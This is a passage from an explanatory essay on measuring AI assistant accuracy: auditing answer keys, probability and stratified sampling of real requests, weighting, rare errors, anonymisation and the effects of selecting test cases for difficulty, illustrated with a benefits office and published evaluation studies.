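Even 4.1% is not an estimate of the error rate across the four test sets. Among the questions that every model got right, only 60 were checked. None had errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% in that group, which would mean about 87 more faulty questions. Another 1,076 questions were not audited at all. They fell outside all three groups because the leading models agreed on them but at least one weaker model differed from the rest.

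No clinician took part in the audit of the key either, and this matters more than the arithmetic. The second reviewer, also an AI model, guarded against hasty flags, but AI models often share their mistakes. On 94 questions, all twelve models missed the recorded answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. The second reviewer also preferred that alternative on 45 of these. The key could be wrong on those 45, or the reviewer could have made the same mistake as the other models. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the audit as model-based and have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

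Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the order. Sixty-five of them were questions that all twelve models had got wrong, so these had lowered every score equally. The only change in order was between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had tied at 86.83% and now scored 89.87% and 89.56%. These percentages imply that each had originally matched the key on 2,671 questions, but 28 of the lower-scoring model's matches were on removed questions, compared with 19 of the other's. The 0.3-point gap is too small to guide a choice between them.

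### When a key agrees with itself

Taiwan's examination keys seem to be much more accurate. The country's Ministry of Examination publishes its past papers with official answers, and Huang and colleagues collected fifteen years of them into a test of 255,854 questions. Examiners often reuse questions, so the official answers could be checked against each other. If the answer to a question is B one year and something else two years later, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

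A program flagged apparent contradictions in 27 of 31,312 groups of repeated questions. A manual check of all 27 found that in 14, the questions had the same wording but referred to different pictures. In nine, the only differences were in spacing or punctuation. In one group the examiners had rewritten the options, and in another the question referred to a patient described elsewhere in the paper. The remaining two were real contradictions. One question, about how to load a ship with two decks so that it stays stable, had the official answer 1/3 in one year and 2/3 in another. The other asked what signal a magnetic sensor produces, and the answer changed from a sine wave to a square wave.

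Huang and colleagues first compared the letters of the correct options in another collection of Taiwanese exam questions and found 322 contradictions. But the options often appeared in a different order from one exam paper to the next. When the team compared the text of the answers instead, only one contradiction remained.

The 31,312 groups of repeated questions contain only two contradictions, so independent slips by examiners must be very rare in these papers. If examiners wrote a fresh answer each time a question appeared, and 1% of those answers were wrong through independent slips, about 2% of repeated questions, or more than 600 groups, would have conflicting answers. But if an examiner copies last year's answer along with the question, or two examiners rely on the same mistaken textbook, the answers agree and the error stays hidden. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the number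 of contradictions as a lower bound on the number of errors.

The check also covers only questions that appeared more than once. Examiners presumably prefer to reuse questions that caused no trouble the first time, so the others may be worse. While building the test, Huang and colleagues discarded 5,430 of the 629,343 questions extracted from the papers because the ministry had voided them. That is many more than the two they found by comparing answers, which suggests that these keys may be accurate partly because someone has already removed many of the bad questions.

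A test set can also record a wrong answer even when the official paper has the correct one. The ministry prints its answers in grids, and a program that reads a grid one cell off gives every question the answer to the one next to it. Huang and colleagues caught this kind of error by checking individual questions against what they knew of the subject, although the overall statistics had looked normal.

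## How are test cases drawn from actual demand?

A correct answer key is of little use to the benefits office if the test cases don't resemble the enquiries it receives. Nobody can tell by reading 400 enquiries whether they are typical of 40,000, so the evidence has to come from how they were chosen. The standard method in survey statistics is to take a probability sample from a sampling frame. The frame is a list of everything that could be drawn, and in a probability sample every item on that list has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The office's frame is its log of the month's 40,000 enquiries.

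### The unit, the period and the exclusions

The office must first decide what counts as one item. Suppose a woman asks on Monday whether she qualifies for housing support, sends a payslip on Wednesday, and asks on Friday why nobody has replied. She has sent three messages, in perhaps two conversations, about one matter. The right unit depends on what the office wants to claim. If the assistant gets 95% of its replies right, a typical matter takes four replies, and errors are independent, only about 81% of matters will be free of errors. Counting messages also gives the most weight to people who write most often.

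Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used several sampling units in *How People Use ChatGPT*. For their main sample, they drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and then one message from each. A message in a twenty-message conversation was therefore one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as the only message in its conversation, and estimates for all messages have to account for this. They drew two more samples from a group of about 130,000 users. One represented users in proportion to the number of messages they sent, and the other included at most six messages per user.

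The log behind their main sample was itself a sample, taken at rates that varied over time, so they adjusted their weights to account for those rates. When sampling happens in stages, the chances of selection multiply. If the benefits office keeps transcripts of half its phone calls and then draws one transcript in 100, each call has a 1 in 200 chance of being selected.

The sampling period matters because demand varies over the year. One month covers a full payment cycle but may miss the weeks after the annual rate change, when people ask different questions. A whole year covers both, but many of its enquiries predate the current rules.

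Almost every log also needs exclusions, and each can change what the accuracy figure describes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new OpenAI models would misbehave. It included only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, traffic from employees, business customers and software developers, and conversations with attached files, which the researchers' software couldn't process. The paper states that its results best represent the remaining traffic.

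Excluding enquiries with attachments would be a serious matter for the benefits office, because people who attach payslips and tenancy agreements are mostly asking about eligibility. The office should record each exclusion with its reason and the number of enquiries it removed. With that number, a reader can work out the worst and best cases. Suppose 3,000 of 40,000 enquiries had attachments and the assistant is right on 92% of the rest. Its accuracy on all 40,000 would be between 85.1%, if it got every excluded enquiry wrong, and 92.6%, if it got them all right.

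### Requests that never reach the log

Even a complete log contains only the requests that got through. *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, a December 2025 audit by the US Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, reports that about 25 million calls to the agency in the 2025 fiscal year ended without the caller receiving service. Some callers hung up or missed the agency's return call, while others couldn't be reached or called when every line was busy. The agency's waiting-time figures exclude these calls, as would a test set drawn from answered calls. The people who give up are unlikely to be a random sample, because someone with little phone credit can't stay on hold for long, even if their problem is urgent.

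Requests also arrive through other channels. If the benefits office logs web enquiries but keeps no record of conversations at its front counter, few people who struggle with forms will appear in the sampling frame. Demand can also shift between channels. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that coding tasks have been moving from its chat product to more automated workflows, so a sample of chats alone would miss more and more of them.

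Usage logs underrepresent requests that people have learned not to make. In an earlier report, Anthropic notes that its usage data has a selection bias because users bring Claude the tasks they are more confident it can do. A log from a weak assistant will therefore contain too few of the questions it handles badly, and users may bring those questions to a better assistant.

Weighting can't correct for requests that had no chance of being selected. The office can still count abandoned calls and ask counter staff and local advice centres what people wanted to know. It can write test cases from their answers, but it should report the results separately because these cases aren't part of its operational demand.

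### Drawing the cases and weighting them

The simplest draw gives every enquiry the same chance of being picked. The office numbers its enquiries from 1 to 40,000, has a computer pick 400 at random, and stores the seed (the number that starts the random generator) so that anyone can repeat the draw. Someone other than the supplier should run it. If a drawn enquiry is unusable, the office should record it as lost, because replacing it with the next one in the log tends to swap difficult cases for easy ones. Rewriting or filtering cases after the draw can shift the mix in the same way.

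A simple random sample of 400 will contain about 280 routine enquiries but only about eight from people in urgent hardship. About one such sample in 25 will contain three or fewer hardship cases. If the assistant is right on five of eight hardship cases, its true accuracy on such enquiries could plausibly be from 31% to 86%.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing from each separately. Suppose the office draws 100 cases from each of its four groups, and the assistant is right on 95% of routine cases, 85% of eligibility cases, 75% of debt cases and 60% of hardship cases. The plain average is 78.8%, but it doesn't measure accuracy on actual demand because it weights the four groups equally, and hardship enquiries are less common than questions about opening hours.

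To get a figure for the office's own demand, each case has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. If N is the number of enquiries in the frame, yᵢ is 1 when the answer to case i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and πᵢ is the chance that case i had of being drawn, then the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is:

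estimated accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

The sum includes every case in the sample. A routine enquiry had a 100 in 28,000 chance of being sampled, or 1 in 280, so each routine case represents 280 enquiries.

| Type of enquiry | Received | Drawn | Weight (1/π) | Correct | Correct × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 28,000 | 100 | 280 | 95 | 26,600 |
| Eligibility | 8,000 | 100 | 80 | 85 | 6,800 |
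| Debts | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 75 | 2,400 |
| Urgent hardship | 800 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| All | 40,000 | 400 | | 315 | 36,280 |

The estimate is 36,280 ÷ 40,000, or 90.7%. The method works because each routine enquiry has a 1 in 280 chance of being sampled and counts 280 times when it is. Averaged over all possible samples, each enquiry therefore counts once, and the estimate equals the true value. The method fails if some enquiries had no chance of selection, or if the chances are unknown.

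The margin of error depends on each group's share of demand, W, its accuracy, p, and the number of cases drawn from it, n:

margin = 1.96 × √( Σ W² p(1 − p) / n )

Here the margin is 3.4 percentage points. The routine group contributes 78% of the sum under the square root because its 100 cases represent 70% of the demand. A simple random sample of 400 would have a smaller margin, about 2.8 points.

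The office should store each case's chance of selection with the case, because anyone who later analyses the sample as if every case had the same chance will get a wrong answer. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can spot money laundering, provides an extreme example. The full test set had 1,015,669 synthetic transactions, of which 0.12% were illicit. The paper reduced it to 3,753 by keeping all 1,251 illicit transactions and sampling the legitimate ones with known chances. If a detector flags every transaction, about 33.3% of its flags are correct in the small set, compared with about 0.123% in the full set. Weighting the small set using the selection chances recovers the full-set figure. Once the results were weighted, the seven language models tested did hardly better than this detector.

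### Which design suits which question

An office that needs only one overall figure can use a simple random sample. This is easy to explain, and every case has the same weight, so there are no separate weights to track. Drawing from each group in proportion to its size (280, 80, 32 and 8 cases) reduces the margin of error slightly, from 2.8 to 2.7 points, because the mix of enquiries no longer varies by chance.

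Equal groups are better when the office needs to know how well the assistant handles each type of enquiry. With 100 hardship cases, an accuracy of 60% has a plausible range of about 50% to 69%. That range is still wide, but it is enough to show that the assistant shouldn't handle these enquiries alone, even though its overall accuracy is 90.7%.

The office can also get most of both benefits by drawing 200 routine cases, 80 on eligibility, 60 on debts and 60 on hardship. The overall margin would be 2.8 points, the same as for a simple random sample, with 60 hardship cases instead of eight. I expect most services with a small, sensitive group of users would want something like this.

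The overall margin is smallest when the number of cases in each group is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation. It gives more cases to large groups and to groups where the assistant's accuracy is closer to 50%. In the example, the groups get about 227, 106, 52 and 15 cases, and the margin is 2.6 points. But the formula requires the accuracies that the test is supposed to measure. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models and use proportional allocation. An office that repeats its test could use last time's accuracies as a guide, though here the margin would be only about a tenth of a point smaller than with a proportional sample.

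### Why complaints make a poor sample

Many organisations already have cases that somebody has looked at, such as complaints, conversations that a supervisor flagged, and answers that went badly wrong. Testing on these distorts any accuracy figure, because they were collected because of how the answer turned out.

Suppose the assistant gives 36,280 right answers and 3,720 wrong ones in a month. People complain about 10% of the wrong answers and, because they dislike the outcome, 0.5% of the right ones. The office receives 372 justified complaints and 181 unjustified ones, so the assistant is right 90.7% of the time overall but in only 33% of the complaints. The office could correct for this if it knew both complaint rates, but it would need a random sample to learn them.

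A much weaker preference for bad outcomes also causes problems. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* using PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and AI models. Participants rated their satisfaction with each of the 68,371 responses they received on a scale of 1 to 100, so the true averages are known. They also repeatedly chose one response to continue with and rejected the others, rating the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1.

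Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which rejected responses came up at about twice the rate of chosen ones, then calculated averages and 95% intervals as if the draw had been fair. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size and compared the results with the true averages in 63 categories. The estimates were biased, and larger samples didn't reduce the bias. The intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time, and even less often as the samples grew.

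Suppose four in ten responses are chosen ones, which would make the true average 65.1. If each chosen response is 0.54 times as likely to be sampled as a rejected one, as in the simulation, the sample will average about 61.4, whether it contains 500 responses or 50,000. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around 61.4 rather than the true average. Once the margin of error equals the bias of 3.7 points, the interval misses the true average about half the time, and with still more labels it almost always misses.

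This simulation favoured rejected responses only mildly, with a correlation of about 0.03 between a response's rating and its selection. Kawano and colleagues say the resulting bias matches that of a typical opt-in online survey panel. They point out that nobody can detect the bias, or check a correction for it, from the labelled cases alone. Adding a model's grades to the human ones doesn't remove the bias.

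Sets of known failures are also a poor way to tell whether a new system is an improvement. If the office tests only on enquiries that its old assistant got wrong, the old assistant will always score zero. A replacement that makes just as many mistakes overall, but on different enquiries, will look much better.

Williams and colleagues compared a random sample of real conversations with a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For the random sample, they cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then checked how often each set correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the random sample were right 92% of the time, while those from the set of past failures were right 54% of the time, hardly better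 than chance.

This comparison covers only the types of prohibited content for which both methods gave a prediction. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as random sampling, because many of them had barely changed. Random sampling was mainly useful where behaviour did change, which is when a buyer most needs a test.

Complaints are an equally poor guide to how common a problem is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report the rule-breaking content they see, and some seek it out.

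Past failures are still good test cases for other purposes. Developers can use them to see what to fix, and can rerun them after each update to check whether an old fault has returned. A complaint can also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for. The office can include complaints in its probability sample by making them a separate stratum. It could draw 50 of the 553 enquiries that led to complaints and 350 of the other 39,447, record the chance of selection in each group, and weight the results as before.

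### Near-duplicates and the appeal of variety

Random samples of real traffic can be repetitive. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) built a test from about 100,000 queries a month on the internal AI platform of T-Tech, a Russian technology company. Most of the traffic came from other software, which inserted a name, number or passage of text into one of a few templates. A random sample reproduced the mix of traffic almost perfectly but was full of near-duplicates.

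They compared this with a method that aims for variety, which starts from a random query and repeatedly adds the remaining query least like any already selected. They also designed a compromise, which masks the variable parts of each query, groups queries that share a template, and takes a number from each group proportional to the square root of its size. Within a group, it again picks the queries that differ most from each other.

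| Method | Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | Distance from real mix of applications (0 is identical) | Distance from real mix of tasks (0 is identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Variety first | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Template groups | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that only the template method improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. Its sample is clearly the better of the two varied ones, but a distance of 0.281 is still a considerable departure from the real mix of applications. Some of this is by design, because the method allocates cases in proportion to the square root of each template's query count. A template with 10,000 queries gets only ten times as many cases as one with 100, although it accounts for a hundred times as much of the demand.

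Weights could correct that imbalance if the program chose queries at random within each group. Instead, it picks the most dissimilar queries, so ordinary ones have a small and unknown chance of selection. This is a reasonable way to find out what a system can handle. For estimating accuracy, it is better to keep the template groups, draw at random within each, and record each query's probability of selection.

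Suppose 12,000 of the benefits office's routine enquiries come from a web form for asking when the next payment is due, and differ only in the person's name and reference number. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 120 of them, and the person checking the answers would learn little from the last hundred. The office can make the form a stratum, draw 60 cases from it, and weight each one to represent 200 enquiries. Deleting the duplicates from the log would reduce 30% of the month's demand to a single enquiry.

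The sample shouldn't be much smaller than 60 cases. Requests with identical wording can differ in difficulty, since the right date may depend on a public holiday or a suspended claim. Even if the assistant gets all 60 right, its error rate on the form could plausibly be as high as 6%, or 720 wrong dates a month.

### Sample size and rare, serious errors

The margin of error for an overall figure depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the service. A simple random sample of 400 has practically the same margin of error whether it comes from 40,000 enquiries or 4 million. A small office therefore needs nearly as many test cases as a very large one.

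The office needs to check more cases if it wants a reliable figure for each group. Measuring accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 370 cases for a very large group, but about 250 for hardship enquiries, since only 800 arrived. At that point, the office might consider checking all 800.

Rare errors are harder to catch with random sampling. Suppose the assistant tells one person in 1,000 to ignore an eviction notice. That is 40 people a month, but two out of three random samples of 400 would contain no such case. Finding none would show only that the rate is probably below about 0.75%, or 300 people a month. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

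The remedy is to sample more heavily where such errors are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores from an existing Pinterest model to give riskier items a higher chance of selection, then weight each item by the inverse of that chance. With the same number of labels, this method found between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations as sampling in proportion to views alone. The risk score never decides whether an item breaks the rules. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

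The benefits office could do something similar with enquiries that mention eviction, hunger or disconnected heating. Suppose it flags 2,000 enquiries and samples 200 of them, each with a weight of 10, then samples another 200 from the 38,000 it didn't flag, each with a weight of 190. Ten dangerous answers among the flagged cases would represent 100 people. A single dangerous answer among the unflagged cases would add 190 more and nearly triple the estimate. The office needs the unflagged cases, just as an audit of an answer key does. But the more heavily it concentrates its sample on flagged cases, the more the estimate depends on whether one unusual case turns up.

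Dobi and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation. Multiplying each item's chance of selection by its risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score, which favours risky items much more strongly, produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the one from the score itself.

The benefit also depends on how well the score predicts errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried similar methods on several datasets. On MNIST's handwritten digits, where their classifier was wrong on about 1% of images, combining strata with a preference for doubtful images reduced the mean squared error of the estimate about ninefold compared with simple random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, the scores matched the actual errors poorly, and drawing by score alone was slightly worse than drawing at random. Adding strata made up for this. An office with no tested way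 of predicting serious errors should therefore favor flagged cases only modestly.

Another option is to combine samples from several periods. Twelve monthly samples of 400 contain 4,800 cases, enough to expect about five instances of an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Pinterest combines its daily samples into weekly averages for the same reason. But the combined figure covers the whole period, so a fault that began last week will barely change it.

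### When to draw again

A sample reflects demand in the period it came from, and demand changes much faster on some services than on others. Tsymboi and colleagues compared two separate periods of their company's traffic and found that no task type's share had changed by more than three percentage points. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of ChatGPT messages between June 2024 and June 2025.

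Some changes in demand require only new weights for the existing test cases. Suppose a news story about a benefit raises eligibility questions from 20% to 35% of the office's enquiries and reduces routine ones from 70% to 55%. At the accuracies measured earlier, the overall figure falls from 90.7% to 89.2%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The office can calculate this from the old cases and the new counts, without labelling new cases.

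When the enquiries within a group change, the office needs new test cases for at least that group, because reweighting the old ones doesn't help. If the income limit goes up, for example, last month's eligibility cases test the old rule, and people will also start asking new questions. The office also needs new cases when it adds a channel, introduces a benefit, or first makes the assistant available to the public, because people may write differently to a machine than to a caseworker.

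Old cases can still be informative. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat of how often newer models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. WildChat also came from different users, who had accepted free access in exchange for sharing their chats, so the data's age probably explains only part of the gap.

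They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than between successive models. This variation led them to suspect that they should have used only the most recent traffic instead of a longer period, though updates to the models' instructions may account for some of the variation.

Drawing and labelling new cases for every small update would be wasteful. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) looked for smaller test sets for a data analysis assistant at Meta that developers test constantly. The full set has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. A fixed set of 100 questions, chosen to cover the range of difficulty, predicted the full score with an average error of 2.65 points, compared with 2.94 for 100 questions drawn at random. Meta adopted the fixed sets, mainly because they were simple to use.

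The benefits office could likewise keep one fixed set to check each update and draw a fresh sample every few months for the accuracy figure it publishes. The fixed set can be no more representative than the larger set it comes from. At Meta, analysts wrote the 519 questions themselves, so even a perfect prediction of the full score would not show how often the assistant answers its users correctly.

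## What changes when a real request becomes a test case?

Few requests can go into a test unchanged. Suppose the benefits office's random draw picks this message: "Hi, me again. Payslip attached like you asked. Does the extra shift mean I lose the housing money?" The sender's account shows two children, and an earlier message mentions a partner who has moved out. To make a test case, someone removes the sender's name, drops the attachment, cuts the earlier messages and tidies the wording. The result is "Does an increase in earnings affect housing support?" An assistant can correctly answer "It may, depending on your income", but that doesn't tell the woman who wrote in whether she will lose her housing money.

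A test of general questions can still be worth running. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, answers only from published guidance. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of that guidance, and accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%. That figure measures how well the assistant explains the rules, so an office that wants its assistant to read payslips and apply the rules to them needs a different test.

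### Removing personal data

Names and reference numbers rarely affect the correct answer, but ages, dates and amounts often do. Suppose the income limit for housing support is 1,500 a month and the woman earns 1,480. To disguise her, a program replaces her income with a random figure within 5% of the real one, between 1,406 and 1,554. More than a third of those figures are over the limit. If the program picks one of them, the correct answer changes from "approve" to "refuse", but the answer key still lists "approve".

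It is safer to alter the request first and decide the answer afterwards. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built in this order, NOHARM, which measures how often AI advice to doctors could harm patients. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. Physicians changed details they considered irrelevant, such as the exact age, laboratory values or medication list, so that nobody could link the case to the original patient. Specialists then reviewed the altered case and its recommendations. Even if a physician had changed a detail that mattered, the specialists judged the same version that the AI systems would see.

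The altered case describes a patient who never existed, so what later happened to the real patient is no longer firm evidence about whether the recorded answer was right.

### Permission to reuse a request

People who ask about a payment don't expect their message to be used in a test. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, an organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and a new use generally has to be compatible with the original purpose for collecting the data. Consent is one possible basis, but a public office would more often rely on its public duties, because someone who needs the money can't easily refuse a request from the office that pays it. Relying on consent would also limit the sample to people who agreed to take part. Health details, which hardship enquiries often contain, need a further justification.

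Anonymous data fall outside these rules, but removing names doesn't make a request anonymous. Neighbours might recognise a foster mother of four in a small village from those facts alone. And as long as the office can trace a case number back to her file, the case remains personal data for the office. This creates some tension with traceability. The office can keep the original, with a list of every change, under the same access rules as any claimant's file, and give the altered version to the supplier and outside checkers.

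Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals can de-identify a record either by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

Contracts can also limit how real requests are used. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Real-POCQi, a test built from questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical questions. An AI model reworded every question, partly to comply with the company's user agreements with the doctors. Patients never signed these agreements, although half of the sampled questions contained some information about a patient. The study excluded any question that might contain protected health information. A review board classed the study as exempt.

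Writing questions from scratch avoids using people's private messages. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) does this with 22,066 questions and answers about UK government services, all based on text from GOV.UK. But questions derived from published pages show what the government has explained, not what people ask or how often.

### Rewriting the question

Claude Opus 4.6 reworded Real-POCQi's questions under instructions to preserve their meaning, difficulty and format, change only very minor details, and avoid copying them verbatim. The published examples are mostly neat, complete questions, such as whether the drug semaglutide is associated with a particular eye disease. Only the reworded versions are public, so readers can't tell whether the doctors typed the questions that way.

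Even small changes to a request can affect a score. For each of NOHARM's 100 cases, specialists picked ten alterations, such as an extra item of medical history, that shouldn't affect the recommendations. Every model did worse on the altered versions. The specialists chose these changes to test robustness, so the results don't show how light rewording affects scores. They do show that a case's difficulty can change even when its correct answer stays the same, and tidying a request could well make it easier.

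The benefits office can measure this by running the assistant on 100 original messages and their tidied versions, all within the office's own secure system. If the assistant gets 91 of the tidied versions right but only 84 of the originals, the tidied test overstates its accuracy by about seven percentage points.

Turning records into entirely new questions carries more risk. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2025) describes a "real-world" medical test of 2,996 questions created from health records and expert-designed scenarios. Ten physicians checked a sample and judged 86% of it factually correct, so about one item in seven failed. The three other medical tests they checked did worse, at 70% to 78%.

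### One turn, without the file

Real-POCQi excluded questions that doctors asked partway through a conversation. This simplifies testing, because the meaning of a follow-up depends on what came before, including another system's replies. But people often write again because the first answer was unclear or didn't fit their situation, and a test made up only of opening questions can't measure whether the assistant recovers. Williams and colleagues kept the earlier context by cutting off real conversations after a user's message.

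Some test builders recreate a sequence artificially. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to turn published case reports into series of three to six multiple-choice questions. Each series follows a patient from first assessment to long-term care, with new facts at each stage. About 42% of the questions require reading an image or a table, which a text-only test would have to leave out. The system being tested still never has to decide what to ask the patient, because it is given the next facts whatever it answers.

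Losing the file matters at least as much as losing the conversation. The Stanford specialists could read the patient's chart, but a system taking the NOHARM test gets only the written case. Wu and colleagues therefore added clarifying information where it was missing, which they acknowledge may have improved the performance of both models and doctors. A benefits case also becomes easier if the office replaces a payslip with the words "net monthly income 1,480". Someone has already found the right line on the payslip, ignored the overtime paid in arrears and converted a weekly figure to a monthly one, so the assistant only has to compare 1,480 with the limit.

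The office can supply a redacted copy of the payslip instead, or report its result as accuracy on cases where a caseworker has already extracted the facts. It can also do some of its review on the original records. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated tests against fixed ground-truth datasets alongside expert analysis of the assistant's conversation logs. The log analysis doesn't require anyone to reduce a conversation to a self-contained question.

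### Dropping unclear requests

NOHARM describes unusually well how real requests became test cases. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 and chose ten of the most frequently consulted specialties. Three physicians read cases at random, looking for 10 to 20 per specialty with enough detail and clinical significance, and found 149 candidates. Specialists from different institutions then reviewed each candidate, which entered the test only if all of them independently approved both the case and its recommendations. The final set has ten cases from each specialty.

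In 61% of cases, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details. The paper's introduction lists as a strength that the cases preserve the "missing context" of real questions, which is hard to reconcile with these edits. The cases are certainly closer to practice than exam questions are, but the test set excludes the vaguest consultations, and others became clearer before they were included.

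On these cases, individual models' recommendations had the potential for severe harm between 2.9% and 24.6% of the time, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The 100 cases were selected, so these rates don't show how often a model would endanger patients across all of Stanford's consultations. It's unclear whether the selection raised or lowered the rates, because requiring enough detail probably makes cases easier, while requiring clinical significance makes errors more serious.

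The benefits office should keep unclear enquiries in the test set if it can. Underspecified descriptions were a fault in the coding tests that OpenAI audited, because the checking programs accepted only one reading. But when someone writes "has it gone through yet?", the correct response is to ask what they mean. Suppose 50 of 400 sampled enquiries are unclear. The assistant answers 322 of the other 350 correctly, or 92%. On the unclear ones, it asks a sensible question 20 times and guesses 30 times. Its accuracy on all 400 is 342 ÷ 400, or 85.5%, and the 30 guesses may be the test's most useful finding.

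### Selecting for difficulty

Developers often prefer hard cases because strong systems get nearly all the easy ones right, which leaves little to distinguish them. For HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks released in April 2026, OpenAI started from a pool of 15,079 examples and overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which they looked for weaknesses in the models.

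Overrepresenting hard conversations in a test can lower a system's average score. Suppose 20% of the conversations in a pool are hard, and a system scores 80 on the ordinary ones and 40 on the hard ones. Its average over the pool is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, or 72. If hard conversations make up 70% of the test, the average falls to 52, even though the system's score on each conversation is unchanged.

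A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 43.7 for answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access. The doctors' score does not mean that they are wrong more than half the time in practice. The Decoder also reports that doctors tried the clinicians' version in their everyday work before launch, across 6,924 conversations, and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The gap between 59.0 and 99.6 reflects both the choice of cases and the standard of judgment, since a safe and accurate reply can still lose marks for what it leaves out.

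If OpenAI published each example's chance of selection, anyone could reweight the score to estimate accuracy on the original pool. That estimate still wouldn't measure accuracy in ordinary use, because doctors wrote the pool for testing, partly to make the models fail, and no clinic receives the same mix of conversations.

Selecting for variety has a similar effect. LiveClin draws on reports of real patients, but Wang and colleagues sampled equal numbers from 72 groups of diseases and favoured different diseases within each group, so that common conditions would not dominate the test as they do a doctor's week. The best of 26 models reached 35.7% case accuracy on LiveClin.

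### Real questions from one platform

Real-POCQi stays closer to actual use than any of these. Doctors sent OpenEvidence more than seven million questions in the week of 7 to 14 June 2026. The study removed those with possible patient identifiers, follow-ups, questions in other languages and requests for tasks such as translation. It then sampled 100 questions in each of 36 specialties, half with patient information and half without. These equal quotas differ from the real mix of questions, and the analysis doesn't reweight the results to match that mix.

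OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Each received questions from their own specialty. For each question, they saw two answers without knowing which systems had written them, and on each of five dimensions they chose the better answer or rated the two about equal. The four systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons across 30 specialties, covering 620 of the 3,600 sampled questions.

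The main measure is the win difference, which is the percentage of a system's comparisons that it won minus the percentage that it lost. These are the results for physicians who saw the answers without citations:

| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
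| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension, and its 95% interval for accuracy ran from 18.4 to 30.8. Its lead was larger when physicians also saw citations. (AI models given the same comparisons generally also put it first but ordered the others differently.)

Real-POCQi has no answer key, so none of these numbers measures accuracy against one. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. In many of these comparisons, both answers may have been right, or both wrong. A hospital can use the results to choose between tools but not to estimate how often the chosen one will mislead its doctors.

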